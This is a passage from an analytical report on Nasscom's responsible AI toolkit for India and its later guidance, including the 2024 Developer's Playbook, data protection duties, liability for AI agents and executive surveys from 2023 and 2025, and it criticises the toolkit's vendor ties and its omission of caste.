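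Fractal also used "transparency" to mean that authorised users could see who was on the video. NITI Aayog had used it to mean opening a system to outside scrutiny, which is nearly the opposite. Fractal concluded that the project passed the "newspaper test", which usually means asking whether a company would be happy to read about its decision in the press. It gave no figures for false alarms, how often officials unmasked someone or any effect on distancing. Fractal's later web page, *Ethical AI implementation in public surveillance systems*, has none either.

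IBM's case is about an unnamed American corporation that wanted to detect bias in its hiring models and explain their decisions to managers. Nasscom reports that, after adopting IBM Watson, the company now monitors for bias and its data scientists have less routine work. The case includes no figures for bias before and after the adoption. One useful point in it is that gender, ethnicity and age can influence a model even if the team leaves them out of the data.

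Microsoft's case is the only one of the three in which a company describes its own product going wrong. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and within 24 hours users had taught it hate speech. Microsoft then developed better content filters and introduced supervisors for systems that learn automatically. The case includes no evidence of how well these measures worked.

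### Tools from the partners

Many of the recommended tools come from companies that helped write the guide. All three toolkits in its tools chapter are IBM's: AI Fairness 360, AI Explainability 360 and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The chapter on building for production relies mainly on Microsoft's tools, and one diagram includes the name of Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. The guide's contributors include Vijay Arya, first author of the explainability paper, and Pranay Lohia and Sameep Mehta, who co-wrote the fairness paper. These three knew the tools well but were also recommending their own work.

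The tools are at least free. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) describes AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, another recommended toolkit, as open source. Fairlearn began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project. But free tools can lead customers to paid ones. Arya and colleagues report that IBM built AI Explainability 360 into its commercial platform, Cloud Pak for Data. *Major U.S. Company achieves fair, explainable hiring*, a summary on a marketing website, describes a user of that platform that appears to be the guide's hiring client. Nasscom does not compare the partners' tools with competing ones.

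However, Nasscom says that teams must use the fairness toolkit only "in a very limited setting", meaning decisions about allocation or risk where the groups to protect are well defined. It adds that the measures do not capture all of fairness and should start a wider discussion, so a good score does not prove that a system is fair.

### How well the guide fits India

Very little in the guide is specific to India. It never mentions caste or any Indian language, and religion appears once, in a list of special kinds of personal data under European law. Most of its bias examples concern race or gender. Nasscom refers repeatedly to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation but names no Indian statute, and its models for monitoring come from the United States and Norway. In one example, a rejected loan applicant would need another 10,000 US dollars of income to qualify.

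Nasscom also warns of legal liability for "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact". Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* that these terms come from American law. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, and argued that fairness work built around Western categories fits India poorly. Caste, gender and religion each need to be addressed separately, and the half of the population without internet access is largely missing from the data.

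Nasscom's contributors could have drawn on this work, which came out more than a year before the kit. *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022), published the month before the launch, also listed caste, region and religion among the main lines of inequality in India. Even IBM's fairness paper had named caste and religion as examples of protected attributes, so the omission is hard to excuse.

In its defence, Nasscom tells every team to identify the groups its system might harm, and an Indian team could well start with caste. The warning about pin codes also helps, because *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a model can infer caste from a pin code, surname, occupation or educational institution without receiving it as data. But Sambasivan and colleagues found that marginalised groups are not fully represented among India's engineers, so many teams may not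 think of these clues unless someone names them.

Caste bias would have been hard to test for even if Nasscom had named caste. A bank needs to know each applicant's group to calculate a disparate impact ratio, and records of people's caste can be misused. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that no AI system in use in India has performance data broken down by caste. Where privacy rules out identifying groups, Nasscom recommends diverse data and a way to complain, but rejected applicants rarely know how others fared. A better option would be to adapt Nasscom's test for individual fairness by submitting invented applications that differ only in surname.

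Nasscom's guidance has a similar gap on language. The 2011 census counted 121 languages with more than 10,000 speakers each. A public service that works in Hindi and English but fails in Santali is a clear case of quality-of-service harm, but the closest example Nasscom gives is a voice assistant that struggles with an accent.

### Before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks after the kit's launch, and the guide has no advice on generative models, which produce text or images. The closest it comes is its mention of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. The advice on documentation, complaints and monitoring still applies to a chatbot, but the disparate impact ratio is harder to apply because a chatbot's answers have no approval rate.

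Researchers have since built tests for such models with Indian categories. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) includes BharatBBQ, which covers 13 categories, among them caste, religion and linguistic group. Some of its questions omit the information needed for an answer, to test whether the model relies on a stereotype, while others include it to test whether the model answers correctly. *RupeeBias* (2026) tests for bias in the economic guidance that language models give, using 87 identities. Its prompts state a user's caste both in English and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

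## What Nasscom built on the kit, and what its surveys show

### The generative AI guidelines of June 2023

Eight months after launching the kit, Nasscom published guidelines on generative AI, which the Architect's Guide does not cover. They came out on 5 June 2023, according to MediaNama's *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023). India still had no AI law, and the government planned to regulate AI through a Digital India Act instead of a separate AI law.

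The kit was written for organisations, but the guidelines also give duties to individuals. According to Fox Mandal's *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines For Generative AI*, a law firm's summary, the duties include these:

- Researchers follow privacy norms and tell the public certain things about their projects.
- Developers assess risks and keep up internal oversight throughout a product's life. They disclose the sources of their data and algorithms, and follow data protection and intellectual property rules when they train a model.
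- Users obey the terms of service, respect other people's rights and do not spread disinformation.

Nasscom had no obvious way to reach users. It wanted to prevent plagiarism in academic research, among other harms, but a student writing an essay is unlikely to look up a software trade association's guidelines.

Much of the developers' list repeats the kit's advice. Frontline reported that the guidelines were not an operational manual. Developers therefore needed the Governance Framework and the Architect's Guide, which Nasscom included links to. A developer who wanted to assess a chatbot's risks would therefore have used a scoring tool that predated ChatGPT.

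MediaNama wondered how the groups would implement the guidelines, "if at all". Anivar Aravind, a public interest technologist in Bengaluru, told Frontline that the guidelines were a good step but that the rollout of AI needed more attention, because India's limited datasets made bias more likely.

Nasscom also planned to enhance the kit and write guidance for specific uses of generative AI, according to Communications Today. No enlarged edition seems to have followed. In 2024, Nasscom still cited the Architect's Guide with its original date of October 2022. It dated the risk tool 11 October 2023, exactly a year after the launch, but that looks more like a typing error than evidence of a new edition.

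### The Developer's Playbook of November 2024

Nasscom published its next guidance for developers as a separate document, *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India* (Shekhar and Mithal, 2024). The playbook has one guide each for generative models, discriminative models and applications. Discriminative models classify things or predict outcomes, as a loan model does. Applications are finished software built on either kind of model.

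Raj Shekhar led Nasscom's work on responsible AI, and Vibhav Mithal was a lawyer at Anand and Anand. They thanked 59 outside readers and Nasscom colleagues for comments. This group was much broader than the kit's 30 contributors and included academics, start-up founders, a psychiatrist and a researcher from the Centre for Internet and Society, a civil society group. It also included Akbar Mohammed of Fractal and Sameep Mehta of IBM, who had both worked on the kit.

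Nasscom (2024) launched the Playbook in New Delhi on 29 November and called it a voluntary framework. Abhishek Singh, the official who had launched the kit, wrote the foreword. By then he was an additional secretary in the electronics and IT ministry.

Shekhar and Mithal cut the kit's seven lifecycle stages to four and listed risks under each:

| Stage | Risks |
|---|---|
| Conception | A system unfit for its purpose; unaccountable development and use |
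| Data | Breach of privacy law; biased, dangerous or illegal outputs; unauthorised use of data; a security breach |
| Design, development and testing | Misuse of another company's model; misuse of outside or AI-generated code; weak security; lack of transparency; outputs that nobody can explain; a model that nobody can interpret |
| Deployment, monitoring and maintenance | Uncontrolled release; misuse by third parties |

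These 14 risks replace the 43 in the risk tool. Each comes with "prompts", mostly instructions beginning with words like "ensure" or "check". The Playbook has no scores, thresholds or heat map, so it avoids the problems of multiplying ratings. But it doesn't help a manager with money to fix only two problems decide which two to fix.

The Playbook covers harm to outsiders better than the risk tool does. In the first stage, developers identify everyone the system is likely to affect directly and describe the benefits and harms for each group. In the hospital example, the analysis would therefore include the rural patients even if the hospital lost nothing from their delayed diagnoses.

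Shekhar and Mithal also added precautions for newer systems. They say developers should have a kill switch or something similar, label AI-generated content, and tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Developers should also keep child sexual abuse material and information about making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons out of their data.

The guide for applications includes two risks, about explanation and interpretation, that the guide for generative models omits. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on a rented model may therefore have to explain the chatbot's answers, although the model's maker has no instruction to make them explainable.

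### One risk in both documents: biased data

The kit and the Playbook handle biased training data very differently.

| Document | What the team does about biased data | What it has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tool | Picks out the relevant entries and scores each one | A position on the heat map |
| Architect's Guide | Looks for seven types of bias, measures fairness between groups and corrects the data or the model | A fairness figure and possibly a changed model |
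| Playbook | Follows a procedure for data quality, checks that the data represent the people and places concerned, and later tests for unfair treatment | A record of the tests |

The bank whose loan model favoured town applicants over villagers could follow that instruction and still have biased data. If villagers make up a fifth of the people it serves and a fifth of its data, the data are representative in the ordinary sense. But if its loan officers were prejudiced against villagers for years, the records reflect that prejudice, and including villagers in the right proportion does not remove it.

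The Playbook's later tests for unfair treatment might catch the problem. Shekhar and Mithal do not specify a measure, though, so the team would need the Architect's Guide to calculate a disparate impact ratio or reweigh the data. They refer readers to that guide in four places:

- page 14, for finding and reducing bias in data
- page 17, for documentation
- page 19, for good practice in machine learning generally
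- page 39, for the same general advice in the guide for applications

The first three are in the guide for discriminative models. The guide for generative models has none, which is odd because its instructions on biased data and documentation are almost identical to those on pages 14 and 17. The general parts of the Architect's Guide would also help developers of language models. The risk tool appears only in the list of references.

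The Playbook is also more specific to India than the kit. It advises developers to consider the language, culture and laws of the places where they will release a system, and its references include two Indian AI companies, Sarvam AI and Krutrim. But Shekhar and Mithal never mention caste, which is also the kit's most serious omission.

### The Data Protection Act

India passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, and the Playbook's most detailed instructions are about following it. A developer who wants to train a model on personal data works through three questions:

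1. Did the person make the data public, or did someone else do so because the law required it? If so, the Act does not apply, but the developer should check and record the source.
2. If not, is the planned use a "legitimate use" under the Act? If it is, the developer does not need consent but should document the data for auditors.
3. If neither applies, has the person agreed? The request for consent must explain what data the company collects and why, how to withdraw consent and how to complain to the data protection board.

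For example, the Act does not cover a phone number that a woman posts on a public page herself, but it still protects the number if a friend posts it without a legal duty to do so. A developer who scrapes both pages may be unable to tell who posted the number, which is one reason to keep a record of sources.

Consent covers only the stated purpose, so training a second model requires new consent. If people withdraw consent, the company must stop processing their data and erase it, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

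Removing the influence of a patient's record from a trained model is much harder than deleting the record from a database. Where erasure is "technically infeasible", Shekhar and Mithal tell developers to register the constraint for internal risk assessment or an external audit. They do not explain whether the Act lets the company keep using the model in the meantime. The instruction needed a warning, because a developer in a hurry could easily take it as permission to do so.

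Shekhar and Mithal repeatedly advise developers to consult "appropriate experts within or outside your company". This is reasonable advice on an untested law, but a start-up without a lawyer would have to pay for much of that help.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong

Shekhar and Mithal define a developer broadly, as any natural person (a human being, not a company) who designs, builds and implements AI and does at least one of several jobs, from handling data to monitoring a released system. Yet many of the instructions concern things only a company can arrange, such as a contract with a data processor. An employee who notices that the company has no complaints procedure usually can't set one up.

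The broad definition also leaves open who has to do what. Suppose a start-up builds the hospital's appointment tool on another company's model, and the tool puts rural patients last. Under the Playbook, both companies should have used representative data. Shekhar and Mithal warn that the document is not "an accountability framework for assigning responsibility among different actors". They advise companies to settle their roles in contracts, but a small firm may have to accept a large supplier's terms.

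In October 2026, DSCI, the data security body that Nasscom set up, released a guide to how existing law applies to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026), DSCI divides responsibility among the companies that use an agent and those that supply its parts, including the model, the tools and the cloud service, and rejects the idea that either the user or a supplier must bear all of it.

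Liability depends largely on who runs the system. If the hospital rents an agent that runs on a supplier's computers, several companies may share the liability. If the hospital runs the agent on its own machines and controls how the agent makes decisions, it will probably bear most of the liability. DSCI calls this a paradox, because the control a hospital might want in order to protect its patients' privacy also exposes it to more legal risk.

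The guide proposes no new standards and is still open to comment. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a live discussion paper. Nasscom's own study of agents, *Enterprise Experiments with AI Agents* (2025), surveyed over 100 companies about their interest, plans and worries, but gave developers no safety procedure.

### The surveys of 2023 and 2025

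Nasscom surveyed executives in late 2023 and again in late 2025. These are the main results available for both years:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives surveyed | 535 | 574 |
| Mature practices, all companies | 29% | about 30% |
| Large enterprises | 43% | 46% |
| Small and medium-sized enterprises | 28% | 20% |
| Start-ups | 19% | 16% |
| Banking, financial services and insurance | 38% | 35% |
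| Technology, media and telecoms | 30% | 31% |
| Healthcare | 21% | 18% |
| Taking formal steps but not yet mature | 31% | 45% |
| Mature companies with an AI ethics board or committee | 55% | 65% |

The 2025 figures come from Analytics India Magazine's *60% AI-ready Firms Mature on Responsible AI, Gaps Persist*. According to Free Press Journal's *60% Of Indian Firms Confident In Scaling AI Have Mature Frameworks*, they were "a clear improvement from 2023".

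The share of mature companies hardly moved, so it does not support this. Free Press Journal also reported that smaller companies and start-ups "gained ground", although the share had fallen from 28% to 20% for smaller companies and from 19% to 16% for start-ups.

The best evidence of progress is the 14-point growth in the group taking formal steps. More companies seem to have started work on responsible AI, though the share that had finished did not grow. Executives may also have judged their companies more strictly in 2025, after two years of experience with generative AI, so practices could have improved even though that share stayed flat. In the 2025 survey, 56% had experienced hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 29% had experienced unintended bias.

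The mix of companies matters as well, because large ones report much higher maturity. The 2023 sample had 206 large enterprises, 64 small and medium-sized ones and 265 start-ups. The press accounts of the 2025 survey do not give the mix, but applying the 2025 rates to the 2023 sample gives:

(206 × 46% + 64 × 20% + 265 × 16%) ÷ 535 ≈ 28%

With the same mix of companies, maturity would have been about one point lower than in 2023, a difference that could easily be chance. The fall among small and medium-sized companies could also be chance, since even a random sample of 64 would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The surveys therefore do not establish that maturity rose or fell.

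The 2023 sample was also not random, because Nasscom found its respondents through an open call online and at its own events, where executives interested in responsible AI were probably easier to find. Nasscom classed any company with annual revenue below 100 crore rupees (1 billion rupees) as a start-up, regardless of its age.

On accountability, 69% of executives in 2023 thought that the main responsibility *should* lie with top management or the board. In 2025, according to Analytics India Magazine, 48% of organisations *placed* it there. The original wording is important because the 21-point drop means very little if Nasscom changed the question from what companies should do to what they do.

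The 2025 headlines used a different number, nearly 60%, which was the share with mature practices among businesses confident about scaling AI responsibly. This is unsurprising, since companies with good safeguards have reason to be confident. An AI-drafted summary above Analytics India Magazine's article omitted the restriction to confident businesses and gave the figure as nearly 60% of Indian firms, about twice the real share. Nasscom had reported a similar figure in 2023, when 61% of the 98 companies that had integrated AI across critical functions called themselves mature.

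### Did anyone use the kit?

The surveys' maturity ratings don't show whether a company used the kit. In 2023, executives rated their company's maturity before they reached the nine questions based on the kit and the generative AI guidelines. A bank with a strong risk department could rate itself mature without ever opening the kit, and a start-up that used the risk tool every month could still choose a modest rating.

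Companies may also have rated themselves too generously. Risk 33 in the kit's library is the lack of an internal body or mechanism against malicious use, yet 45% of the companies that called themselves mature in 2023 did not report having an ethics board or committee. Some may have had another mechanism, but the survey provides no evidence of one.

Nasscom reported no figure for use of the kit in its 2023 survey, and the press accounts of the 2025 survey mention none. Nasscom could easily find out by asking companies which parts of the kit they have used and what they changed because of it. For now, the clearest traces of the kit are in Nasscom's later work: the links in the 2023 guidelines, the four references in the Playbook and the nine survey questions.

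### Voluntary rules in 2026

The government still relies mainly on existing law and voluntary measures. It published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, and Nasscom welcomed them. According to the law firm JSA (2025), the government preferred existing laws to a new AI Act and wanted an Indian risk assessment framework based on evidence of actual harm. Companies would have to obey the law, but disclosing information about their systems would be voluntary. The guidelines are not binding, though the legal publisher Mondaq notes that they recognise the need for enforcement and for legal amendments to fill gaps.

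Their seven principles overlap with the kit's and add innovation. One of them, understandability, calls for clear explanations of AI systems "to the extent technically feasible", according to a Press Information Bureau document. The Playbook has a similar exception for erasing data. Both exceptions give companies an incentive to decide that the task is infeasible.

AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) records that binding, amended rules on synthetically generated information, which covers deepfakes, came into force on 20 February 2026. They are part of the rules for online intermediaries, such as social media platforms.

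The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras says self-regulation must be voluntary and flexible, and that companies that ignore it may still suffer damage to their reputation or some consequence within their industry. The kit is flexible, but customers have no list of the companies that use it, so they can't punish the ones that don't.

Flexibility is the best argument for the voluntary approach. Nasscom published guidelines about six months after ChatGPT's release and could correct them without waiting for parliament. Voluntary guidance also lets a small company start with the parts it can afford. A detailed law written in 2022 might have offered as little guidance on generative models as the Architect's Guide did.

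However, the companies that most need the guidance may be the least likely to follow it. The government's demand for evidence of harm before it makes new rules makes the problem worse. Under the Playbook, companies should set up ways to report incidents, but they don't have to publish the reports. If they keep their failures private, the government will have less evidence to act on.

The absence of rules does not benefit every business either. In the 2025 survey, 20% named regulatory uncertainty as a barrier to responsible AI, and large enterprises and start-ups were particularly concerned about it. Some of these companies might accept stricter rules if they were clearer. Satish and Syal's proposal to match the rules to the risk would have given them some of that clarity.

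Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents have since reopened the question of binding oversight and independent testing in India. Nasscom's Responsible AI Hub organised a conference in Bengaluru before India's AI summit of February 2026, according to Infosys BPM. In June it held a closed-door consultation with the UN human rights office on putting AI principles into practice, according to Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026).
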